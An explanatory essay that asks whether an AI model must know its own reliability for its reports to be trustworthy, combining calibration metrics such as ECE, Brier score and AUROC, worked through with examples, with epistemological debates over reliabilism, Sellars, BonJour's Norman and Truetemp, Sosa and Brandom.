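# Must an AI Model Know Its Own Reliability for Its Reports to Be Trustworthy?

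## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A report is any statement by an AI model that someone may act on, such as an answer to a question, a diagnosis, or a message that a piece of software now works. The overseer is the person or institution deciding whether to act. Overseers usually judge a model by its track record, meaning the accuracy they find when they grade a sample of its past reports against the truth. A model can have an excellent track record without representing how accurate it is, much as a thermometer can be accurate without containing any information about its margin of error. The question is whether a good track record is enough to make a model's reports trustworthy, or whether the model must also have some grasp of when it is likely to be right. This question is partly philosophical and partly experimental.

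Two hypothetical models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 900 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 90%. The second gives 800 answers a confidence of 97.5% and the other 200 a confidence of 60%, and it is right at exactly those rates, with 780 of the 800 and 120 of the 200 correct. The models are equally accurate overall and neither one's confidence figures are misleading, but only the second's figures show which answers are more likely to be right.

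The second model's marks show an overseer where to find most of its errors, since 80 of the 100 are among the 200 answers marked 60%. The first model's errors could be anywhere among its answers. How useful the marks are depends on how much harm an error does and how much effort a check takes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that two models that are right 90% of the time "are not interchangeable" if only one of them flags its errors.

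The example also separates two things that "knowing one's own reliability" could mean. A model could know how often it is right on average. The first model's figure is a correct average, but a developer could get the same effect by adding "90% sure" to every answer from a model that cannot assess itself at all. A model could also know which cases are risky, in which case its stated confidence has to change from case to case. A source can have this second kind of knowledge without the first. For example, a surveyor may be able to tell her shaky readings from her solid ones without knowing whether the solid ones are right 99% of the time or 80%. Self-knowledge of reliability covers both kinds and means a model's accurate representation of how likely it is to be right, in general or in the case at hand.

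### Trust, trustworthiness and who has to know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Here, the overseer may have the attitude and the model may have the property. The entry calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. Someone who checks an adviser's references and still gets swindled had justified trust that was not well-grounded. Someone who chooses an adviser by appearance and happens to get a trustworthy one had well-grounded trust that was not justified.

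Most philosophers also think that trust is more than reliance. On the philosopher Annette Baier's account, a broken alarm clock can disappoint the people who rely on it, but only those they trust can betray them. Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance; candidates include goodwill and moral obligation. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) argues that AI cannot be trustworthy in this moral sense, because it cannot do the right thing for the right reasons. The paper also argues that AI does not need to be, as long as it is reliable and the people using it learn how reliable it is.

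A less demanding notion of trustworthiness fits the overseer's problem better. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues treat a language model as trustworthy if it is competent at the information-giving tasks it is meant to do. Even this may require more than accuracy, because they add, following the philosopher Karen Jones, that a trustworthy party signals what others can and cannot entrust to it, so that others can adjust their trust. Whether a trustworthy model must know its own reliability depends in large part on whether that signal must come from the model itself or could be a label written by somebody else.

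All of these notions depend on reliability. Dorsch and Deroy take their definition from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, who in 1976 called a process reliable if it produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also do so in relevant situations that have not come up. For an AI model, reliability is the tendency to produce true reports over a stated range of cases. The range is part of the claim because a score of 90% on 1,000 history questions depends on the questions as well as the model. The set of cases used to calculate such a score is its reference class.

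On one view, a report deserves reliance only if whoever makes it has some grasp of how likely it is to be right. On another, the audience must know that the source is reliable. For example, a nurse who has seen a thermometer's test certificate can rely on it, even though the thermometer cannot assess its own accuracy. A third possibility is that nobody has to know. A commuter who glances at a station clock seems to learn the time if the clock is accurate, even if they have never wondered who maintains it. Externalists can accept this because they hold that a belief's standing can depend on facts of which the believer is unaware, but internalists deny it.

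If the source must know its own reliability, AI developers have to build self-assessment into the model. If the audience must know it, the developers or someone else can grade the model's reports and publish the results. If nobody must know it, developers only have to make the model accurate.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the reports given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it formally. Write Y for the true answer, Ŷ for the model's answer and P̂ for its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

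$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Both imaginary models pass this test. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for right reports than for wrong ones. The first model has none, since its confidence is 90% whether it is right or wrong. Psychologists call calibration and discrimination "metacognitive calibration" and "metacognitive sensitivity", and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies these terms to AI too.

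Researchers do not all use "calibration" the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that calibration separates their two 90% models, but the advantage they describe, errors that stand out from correct answers, is discrimination. They also point out that a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though it gives its errors the same confidence as its correct answers.

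*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses the example of a hypothetical place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Researchers put numbers on these properties with three standard measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) covers calibration alone. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

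$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Both models score 0, which is perfect. An overconfident version of the second model splits the questions into the same two groups and gets the same results, but marks them 100% and 80% instead of 97.5% and 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 2.5 and 20 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.06.

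One known weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the researcher draws the bins, because overconfidence on some answers in a wide bin can cancel underconfidence on others. A model can also bring ECE to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as the first model does. Foster and Hart recall a 1998 proof by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

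The Brier score is harder to satisfy in that way. It comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau, and in its usual modern form it is the average squared distance between the confidence p given to an answer and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

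A lower Brier score is better. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the second scores 0.0675. The overconfident twin scores 0.076, so it beats the first model despite being worse calibrated. Foster and Hart explain that this can happen because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part (the average squared gap between each confidence level and the actual frequency at that level) and a refinement part (the average variance of the outcomes within each level). The calibration and refinement parts are 0 and 0.09 for the first model, 0 and 0.0675 for the second, and 0.0085 and 0.0675 for the twin. Changing the confidence assigned to each group affects only the calibration part, so lowering the refinement part requires sorting the cases into better groups.

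Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by giving a 30% chance of rain every time, which scores 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Both figures are double their modern equivalents because Brier counted the error for rain and the error for no rain.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name from signal detection, but the quantity has a simple meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out for radiologists. Pick one diseased and one healthy patient at random. The area is the chance that the reader of their scans rated the diseased one as more suspicious, with a tie counting as half. In their worked example a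 reader rated brain scans from 109 patients on a five-point scale, and the area came to 0.893. For a model's reports, AUROC is the chance that a right report gets higher confidence than a wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, there are 90,000 pairs. The first model ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. The second model ranks 780 × 80 = 62,400 pairs correctly and ties on 25,200. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (62,400 + 12,600) / 90,000 = 0.833. The twin's AUROC is also 0.833, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

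*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a participant gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The participant's discrimination is perfect, but their calibration is terrible. The last row of the table applies this case to the same 1,000 questions.

| Confidence given (900 of 1,000 answers right in every row) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
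| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| 97.5% on 800 answers, 60% on 200 | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.833 |
| The same two groups, marked 100% and 80% | 0.06 | 0.076 | 0.833 |
| 100% on every right answer, 99% on every wrong one | 0.099 | 0.098 | 1 |

Some rows are easier to repair than others. An overseer with a graded sample can turn the third row into the second by reading "100%" as 97.5% and "80%" as 60%, and can make the last row perfect by reading "99%" as "wrong". Relabeling can't help the first row, because every answer there has the same mark. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that developers can often correct calibration afterwards with a formula fitted to past results, but that improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

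Real models can also have one of these properties without the other. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was overconfident. *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* (2025) compared 80 models and found that well-calibrated models were not necessarily good at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, and that high accuracy did not guarantee either property.

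The two imaginary models are equally accurate, but AUROC is harder to interpret when models differ in accuracy. Servajean and Servajean argue that skill at a task limits how much information is available for judging one's own answers, so a higher AUROC may reflect better answers rather than better self-assessment. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology that researchers can use to estimate how much of the available information the confidence ratings reflect.

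### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

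The token probabilities give one kind of confidence. Multiplied together, they give the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_t p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. Long answers get low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is about 0.88. Both figures measure how likely the model is to produce those exact words, which is different from how likely the words are to be true. For example, "Paris" and "It is Paris" give the same correct answer, but its probability is split between the two wordings.

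Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. The model generates the phrase "90% sure" token by token, like any other text, and it need not match the token probabilities of the answer, which most users don't see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either the stated confidence or the token probabilities can be well calibrated when the other is not.

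Researchers with access to a model's internals can also read its activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and estimate whether its forecast is correct. The model may not itself know what a probe extracts, because researchers trained the probe on graded answers that the model may never have seen.

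### Distribution shift

All the figures above depend on future questions being similar to past ones. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume, for the correction methods they test, that the cases used for training, for fitting the correction and for the final test all come from one distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it meets in use. The mix can change, so that the second model faces 800 of the questions it marks 60% and only 200 of the others. New kinds of questions can also arrive. On tax law, the same model might still mark answers 97.5% but get only 70% of them right, and the overseer would have no sign of this until somebody graded the results.

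Training a model to assess itself does not necessarily remove the problem. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer a factual multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' real accuracy. In other domains, they in effect tracked how consistently each model would pick the same option, which a model can do even when that option is wrong.

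## Must someone who reports reliably know that they are reliable?

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued about this for some seventy years, mostly with human believers in mind. Some ask what turns a true belief into knowledge. Others ask what makes a belief justified, and most of these allow that a justified belief can be false. Knowing that one is reliable might be required for either knowledge or justification, so it matters which one an argument is about.

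### Reliability on its own

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), the philosopher David Armstrong argued that people can have knowledge without knowing that they are reliable. He compared beliefs to thermometer readings. A broken thermometer that happens to show the right temperature is like a lucky true belief. A sound thermometer shows the right temperature because its construction and the laws of nature tie its reading to the temperature. On Armstrong's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a belief that isn't inferred from anything else is knowledge if it has properties that, by the laws of nature, guarantee its truth. The believer doesn't have to know what those properties are, or even that the belief has them.

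Alvin Goldman moved the discussion to justification in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), requiring only that the process behind a belief tend to produce true beliefs, not that it guarantee them. He started from examples. People call beliefs unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, all of which often lead to error. Beliefs from perception, memory and good reasoning mostly turn out true, and people call them justified. The same pattern holds for degrees of justification. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it far away, and good looks are right more often than glimpses.

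Goldman concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. His definition has two clauses, because some processes start from other beliefs and some don't:

- A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, such as vision.
- A belief that results from a process working on other beliefs, such as reasoning, is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true.

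No other belief is justified. The second clause has a weaker test because even perfect reasoning can yield falsehoods from false premises. Goldman sets no exact threshold for reliability, and he admits that a process's reliability depends on how broadly one describes it, which is a form of the reference class problem.

Goldman's definition deliberately includes no condition about what the believer thinks of the process. He points to people who have forgotten their evidence. Someone may have learned a date from an excellent source years ago and now remember only the date. They couldn't defend the belief, but on Goldman's view it is still justified. He writes that people lack "privileged access" to many facts about themselves, including whether their beliefs are justified.

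Armstrong and Goldman are both externalists. Internalists reply that justification depends on what is available to the believer's own mind, but they disagree about how much has to be available. Many are evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's version, on which a person's ultimate evidence consists of their experiences. A child who sees a tree has such evidence even if she has no opinion about her eyesight. So an internalist can reject Goldman's theory without requiring believers to know that they are reliable, though Wilfrid Sellars and Laurence BonJour do require something like that knowledge.

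### Sellars's requirement

Sellars rejected the comparison with a thermometer in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), long before Armstrong made it. He imagines a man called Jones who reports, "This is green." On what Sellars calls the "thermometer view", the report expresses knowledge if it comes from a settled tendency to say "This is green" when looking at green things in standard conditions, such as daylight.

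Sellars thinks that a report such as "This is green" must meet two conditions to express knowledge. First, it must have authority, which on his view can only mean that somebody could infer from the report that a green thing is present. A thermometer reading meets this condition too, because people infer the temperature from it. Second, the reporter must recognise that authority, which Sellars calls the decisive hurdle. Recognising it requires being able to make the inference. The reporter therefore needs the concept of green, some idea of what standard conditions are, and the knowledge that their saying "This is green" in those conditions is a reliable sign of something green. A parrot trained to squawk "green" at green things would meet the first condition but not the second.

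The requirement seems to create a regress. Jones can know that this leaf is green only if he knows that his colour reports are reliable. That is a general fact, and his evidence for it must come from past occasions when he said "green" and the thing was green. If he knew on each of those occasions that the thing was green, he must already have known that his reports were reliable, which would take still earlier evidence, so a child could never begin to acquire such knowledge.

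Sellars answers that Jones must have the knowledge now but need not have had it at the time. Suppose a girl of three says "green" out of habit whenever she sees grass. At eight she understands what colours are, remembers that the grass was green when she called it green, and can cite those occasions as evidence that her colour reports are reliable. She now has observational knowledge, which she lacked at three. Her early reports came only from habit, so they didn't depend on anything she knew before.

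This stops the regress through time, but the justification in the present is still circular. The eight-year-old supports her reliability with memories of what she saw, but those memories count as evidence only if she is a reliable observer. Using a source's own outputs to confirm its reliability is called bootstrapping. Sellars accepts that general knowledge and observation support each other in different ways. He thinks the whole system is rational because people can question any part of it, "though not all at once".

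Whether to accept the requirement depends on what one thinks it means to call something knowledge. For Sellars, it means placing it in "the logical space of reasons", or treating it as a claim the person can justify. If Sellars is right, a report that Jones can't justify isn't knowledge, however regularly such reports are true. For Armstrong, knowledge is a natural relation between a belief and a fact, and doesn't require the ability to justify the belief. Sellars's view has the awkward result that the three-year-old doesn't know the grass is green.

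### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour tried to show, without assuming Sellars's view of knowledge, that reliability is not enough. His *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) addresses another regress. If every justified belief needs support from another justified belief, the chain of support never ends. Externalists can stop the chain at a belief with no supporting reasons, as long as it stands in the right relation to the facts. BonJour argues that a reason for such a belief would take this form: the belief has a certain feature, beliefs with that feature are likely to be true, and therefore this belief is likely to be true. Externalists require only that the two premises be true, but BonJour thinks the believer must also grasp them.

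He argues for this with four reliable clairvoyants. The first three hold on to their beliefs against evidence. Samantha believes that the President is in New York despite news reports, faked as part of an official hoax, that he is in Washington. Casper has tested his clairvoyance, and it seemed to fail. Maud has read the scientific case against clairvoyance. An externalist could deal with all three by adding that a believer must not ignore evidence of being wrong or unreliable.

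BonJour designed the fourth case, Norman, to get past that amendment. Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable, but he has never checked it and has no evidence for or against his having such a power, or against the possibility of it. One day he comes to believe, with no other evidence, that the President is in New York, and he is right. By Goldman's original definition the belief is justified. BonJour thinks it plainly isn't, and he argues from two possibilities:

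- Norman may believe that he is clairvoyant and rely on this. He has no reason at all to believe it, so it is irrational, and so is the belief about the President that rests on it.
- Norman may have no such belief. From his own standpoint there is then no way he could know where the President is, and he ought to treat the idea as a hunch and drop it.

BonJour adds that Norman also believes the Attorney General is in Chicago, on ordinary evidence that is fairly good but not good enough for knowledge. If Norman had to bet a fortune on either this belief or his clairvoyant one, BonJour says, it would be more reasonable for him to bet on the belief about the Attorney General, although his clairvoyance is more reliable.

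Some of the intuition may come from the word "clairvoyance", since most readers don't believe in it. Keith Lehrer's 1990 case, quoted in Nagel's *Knowledge and Reliability* (2012), removes this distraction. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device combines a very accurate thermometer with a computer that causes thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer asks whether Truetemp knows this and answers, "Surely not," because Truetemp can't tell where the thought came from and doesn't realise how accurate his temperature thoughts are.

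The Truetemp case takes Armstrong's comparison literally by putting a thermometer inside a believer. Lehrer draws a conclusion about knowledge and BonJour about justification, but their reasoning is similar. If the intuitions about these cases are right, a reliable process alone is not enough for knowledge or justification. That doesn't show that the missing ingredient is knowledge of one's own reliability. Norman and Truetemp lack that knowledge, but they also lack ordinary evidence for their beliefs, have strange faculties, and arguably ignore signs that something odd is going on.

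Externalists also face the reverse of Norman's case, in which someone is unreliable but seems justified. In Beddor's version, all of Renée's experiences are illusions produced by an evil demon. When she seems to see a tree, there is no tree, but most people feel that she is justified in believing there is one because everything seems to her just as it would to someone who really saw a tree.

### Replies that keep the reporter ignorant

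The oldest reply is that critics confuse two levels of justification. William Alston made this charge in "Level Confusions in Epistemology", published in 1980 in the same volume as BonJour's paper, and in 1983 he directed the argument at Sellars and BonJour by name. A person can be justified in believing that it is raining without being justified in believing that they are justified, just as they can know something without knowing that they know it. Norman can't show that his belief has a good source, but this establishes only that he lacks the higher-level belief that he is justified. If the lower level always required the higher, each higher-level belief would need another above it, and nobody could complete the series.

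Alston is right that the step from one level to the next needs an argument, but Sellars and BonJour both offer one. Sellars argues from the nature of knowledge, and BonJour from cases in which people judge the lower-level belief itself to be faulty. Calling the step a confusion doesn't explain why Norman's belief about the President seems irrational. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, disputes BonJour's premise, arguing that it relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. If a belief can be justified without resulting from responsible conduct, then Norman's irresponsibility counts against Norman but doesn't settle whether his belief is justified.

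Goldman discussed a similar case in 1979, before BonJour published his. A man's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that year are fabrications. He has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he still believes the memories. The process that produced his beliefs is reliable, but the beliefs seem unjustified.

The obvious repair is to require some view about one's own reliability, and Goldman tries three versions. He could require the man to believe *justifiably* that his memory is reliable, but then the definition of justification would be circular. He could require only that the man believe it, but a man who believed it out of stubbornness would meet that requirement. Or he could require that a reliable process produce this second belief as well. Animals and young children would then have no justified beliefs, because they have no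 beliefs about where their beliefs come from. It is also unclear why adding a second reliably produced belief would help if a reliable process can't justify the first.

Goldman instead adds the condition that a reliably formed belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available that, if also used, would have led them to give the belief up. The man could have thought through what his parents told him, and he would then have stopped trusting the memories. Goldman limits the condition to processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, since no one can be expected to gather all further evidence.

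In 1986 Goldman applied the same thinking to Norman. He doubted that an adult could have no evidence about whether he is clairvoyant. If Norman had been clairvoyant all his life, he would have noticed himself believing things for no apparent reason and later finding them confirmed. He hasn't noticed this, so he has evidence that he isn't clairvoyant, and he ignores it. Truetemp has similar evidence, since he knows that people can't ordinarily tell the temperature to the degree. If this is right, both men's beliefs are flawed because they disregard reasons for doubt, as Samantha, Casper and Maud do.

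Beddor tests this diagnosis with a baby. Baby Norman lies in his crib and believes, through sight, that his mother is standing over him and, through reliable clairvoyance, that his father is in the kitchen. He has not lived long enough for a lack of confirmation to count as evidence. Beddor is inclined to call the baby's clairvoyant belief justified and thinks it is at least epistemically better than the adult's. Some people still feel that something is wrong with it. Because the baby is reliable but genuinely has no evidence for or against his reliability, the dispute over his belief comes down to intuition.

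Other philosophers point to different features of the examples. Nagel argues that the two men aren't reliable after all. In Lehrer's story, Truetemp has a thought about the temperature and then accepts it even though it puzzles him. Someone who accepts puzzling, intrusive thoughts without reflection would accept false ones in other circumstances, so the process as a whole is unreliable even though every belief it has produced so far is true. But Lehrer makes the acceptance itself an effect of the implant, and one can imagine an implant that produces trust in temperature thoughts alone. Nagel replies that readers find it hard to imagine belief forming without any self-conscious step, so their intuitions about that version deserve little weight. Goldman later offered another explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls approved-list reliabilism.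 On this view, people carry mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and clairvoyance resembles items on the bad list. They judge Norman by that resemblance, even when they are told that his powers are reliable.

Jack Lyons has suggested that a belief that isn't inferred is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, and a surgical implant didn't develop that way. He describes an alien, Nyrmoon, whose species evolved clairvoyance as a normal sense. Nyrmoon's clairvoyant beliefs seem justified even though he has never thought about whether the sense works. Beddor replies with Nyrmoon's cousin, who was born without clairvoyance but acquired an even better form of it from exposure to radioactive waste an hour after her birth. Beddor finds her beliefs just as justified. Juan Comesaña has proposed that a reliable process must also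 work from evidence, which Norman lacks. But Norman's hunches could come with a distinctive feeling that occurs only when they are true, and it is hard to say why that feeling wouldn't be evidence.

### Beddor's repair

Beddor thinks Goldman was right to bring in reasons for doubt, but that Goldman's condition about available processes doesn't capture them. In one of Beddor's counterexamples, Dina sees a sculpture that looks red. Steph, who works at the museum, tells her it is a white sculpture under red lights. Then Cora, the curator, tells her that Steph is thinking of another exhibit. Dina can now go back to believing the sculpture is red. But trusting Steph is still a reliable process available to her, and using it would make her give up the belief, so the belief is still unjustified under Goldman's condition.

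Under Beddor's "Reasons Reliabilism", a reason to believe something is a state that a reliable process available to the person would turn into that belief. A justified belief rests on a reason that survives all challenges. A reason to think the belief false can challenge the original reason, and so can a reason to think that the original reason is no guide to the truth. Beddor uses a procedure from John Pollock to work out which reasons survive. At level 0, every reason is in. At each later level, a reason is in unless it is challenged by a reason that was in at the previous level. A reason survives if it is in at every level from some point onwards.

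| Dina's reason | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sculpture looks red | In | Out | In | In |
| Steph's report of red lights | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Cora's report that Steph is mistaken | In | In | In | In |

On this account, Norman's clairvoyance gives him a real reason to believe that the President is in New York. But his hunches have never been confirmed, and he has heard about fraudulent clairvoyants. These are reasons to think that his hunches are unreliable, and he knows nothing that rebuts them, so his belief is unjustified. The theory does not require believers in general to know that they are reliable.

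Someone who has good grounds to doubt their own reliability needs evidence of it to be justified in continuing to believe. Norman could restore his justification by checking a hundred of his hunches and finding them right, just as Cora's report restores Dina's justification for trusting her eyes. Baby Norman doesn't need such evidence because he has no good grounds for doubt.

Beddor also extends reliabilism to degrees of confidence, which are neither true nor false. He replaces truth with accuracy, meaning how close a confidence comes to the truth, which the Brier score also measures. A confidence is then justified if the process behind it tends to produce accurate ones. He draws on a theorem by R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew about conditionalizing, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. For any plan of revision that breaks the rule, some plan that follows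 it is more accurate whatever the world is like. If the theorem carries over to the processes people use, Norman's confidence is less accurate because he ignores the evidence about himself. But the result depends on adding up a plan's accuracy before and after the evidence arrives, and Beddor leaves open whether that is the right way to measure a process's reliability.

### Choosing which shots to take

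Ernest Sosa seeks a middle position by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) he compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits *because* of the skill. A well-aimed arrow that one gust blows off course and another blows back is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge", which requires no view about oneself. "Reflective knowledge" also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. Truetemp could therefore have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge, so Sosa can partly agree with both Armstrong and Lehrer.

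*Knowing Full Well* (2011) replaces the archer with a hunter. Unlike an archer in a competition, who shoots when her turn comes, a hunter has to decide which shots are worth taking. She therefore needs a second skill, judging whether the distance, the light and her own ability make a hit likely enough. She might foolishly try for a distant animal and hit it through skill, or sensibly take a shot and miss. For Sosa, a performance is best when the hunter hits through skill and her sound judgment of her chances guides the shot.

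A hunter who hits 90% of close targets and 20% of distant ones will hit 55 out of 100 if she shoots at 50 of each. If she can tell close from distant and passes up the distant ones, she hits 45 out of 50. This ability to tell them apart is discrimination, in the sense of the two imaginary models with 900 right answers. It raises her hit rate without improving her aim, but only because she is free not to shoot. A reporter who can say "I don't know" is in the same position. In this respect, Sosa's second-order competence is closer to knowing which cases are risky than to knowing one's average success rate.

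In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith objects to giving this second look special standing. Philosophers recommend reflection because ordinary belief formation sometimes goes wrong, but reflection is also a psychological process that sometimes goes wrong. If a belief is suspect until the believer has examined it, then the result of that examination is suspect until it has been examined too, and so on without end. Kornblith also cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position had affected their choice. Reflection of this sort can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

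The value of reflecting on one's beliefs depends on how well reflection separates true beliefs from false ones. Suppose someone has 100 beliefs, 90 of them true, and drops 14 after reflection. If those 14 include half of the false beliefs, 81 of the remaining 86 are true, or about 94%. If the 14 are dropped at random, the share of true beliefs stays at about 90%, and the person loses a dozen or so true beliefs without becoming more reliable.

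Sosa can avoid an endless demand for further judgments, because the hunter's judgment of her chances has to be apt but does not need another judgment about it. But this concedes a good deal to Kornblith. If a second-order judgment is good enough simply because it comes from a reliable skill, it has the same standing that Armstrong gave to first-order beliefs. For both Sosa and Goldman, people have to rely at some level on a process they have not checked.

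### The reporter and the listener

Philosophers have not settled whether Baby Norman's beliefs are justified, and perhaps they can't, since people's intuitions about him differ. But a believer can clearly be reliable without knowing it. The internalists who invented Norman and Truetemp stipulate that both are reliable. Philosophers also widely agree that a believer who has good reason to doubt their own reliability can't simply ignore that reason. A believer who can tell good cases from bad ones can also avoid some errors by holding back in the bad ones, provided that they tell them apart reliably.

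The discussion so far concerns whether the reporter's own belief is justified, but a listener may have different evidence. Suppose that a friend has written down Norman's hunches for years and found every one of them correct, without telling him. Norman should still bet on the Attorney General, and the friend should bet on the President. Both bets are reasonable given what each of them knows. Renée's case is the reverse, because her beliefs may be beyond reproach, but someone who knew about the demon would be foolish to act on her reports. Robert Brandom makes a similar point with an expert on pottery who doubts her own eye. Sosa gives a more everyday example in *Judgment and Agency* (2015), about a patient at an eye test who feels that he is guessing at the letters on a low line of the chart but gets them right year after year. The patient may not know which letters are there, but the optician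 can use the chart and the past results to find out how good his eyes are, without asking him how sure he feels.

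## What a listener needs to know about a source

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998), Robert Brandom introduced an expert on Central American pottery who, after years of study, can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by eye. She doesn't trust this ability, so she examines a fragment under a microscope and runs chemical tests before she publishes anything about it. But her colleagues have followed her work for a long time and have noticed that her first impressions turn out to be right. When she glances at a fragment and is inclined to call it Toltec, they have good reason to believe that it is.

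Brandom thinks the colleagues could reasonably say afterwards that she knew the fragment was Toltec before she reached for the microscope. He therefore drops Sellars's requirement that reporters recognise their own reliability, but keeps a role for reasons. On his account, calling the expert reliable means endorsing an inference from what she is inclined to say to what is true. The colleagues make that inference and must defend it if challenged. De Brasi (2015), in *Reliability and Social Knowledge-Relevant Responsibility*, similarly proposes that a community can share, over time, the responsible conduct that knowledge seems to require.

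The inference can be good in one range of cases and bad in another. Goldman imagined a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts that look real from the road. Brandom adds wider regions around the district. Suppose the district has one real barn and 999 fakes, and the rest of the state has 99,000 barns, all real. If the driver calls everything that looks like a barn a barn, he is right 0.1% of the time in the district and about 99% of the time in the state. Brandom concludes that the facts about the driver and the buildings don't determine whether he is reliable, because anyone who calls him reliable has to choose a range. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this doesn't undermine a theory that explains knowledge through conditional probabilities. Even if Zalabardo is right, the colleagues still have to decide whether the expert's record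 covers fragments from a site she has never worked on.

Brandom also denies that everybody could be like the expert. She can believe that a fragment is Toltec only because she grasps what follows from this, such as that it isn't Aztec, and what would count against it. Brandom thinks that if the members of a community responded reliably to things but never gave or asked for reasons, they would have no beliefs and so no knowledge, like the parrot that squawks "green". Knowledge without reasons can therefore exist only as an exception among people who usually do have reasons. John McDowell has criticised Brandom's account of observational knowledge, with objections about both meaning and justification. Čukljević (2021), in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*, finds that the objections about justification face serious difficulties and that McDowell would do better to press the ones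 about meaning.

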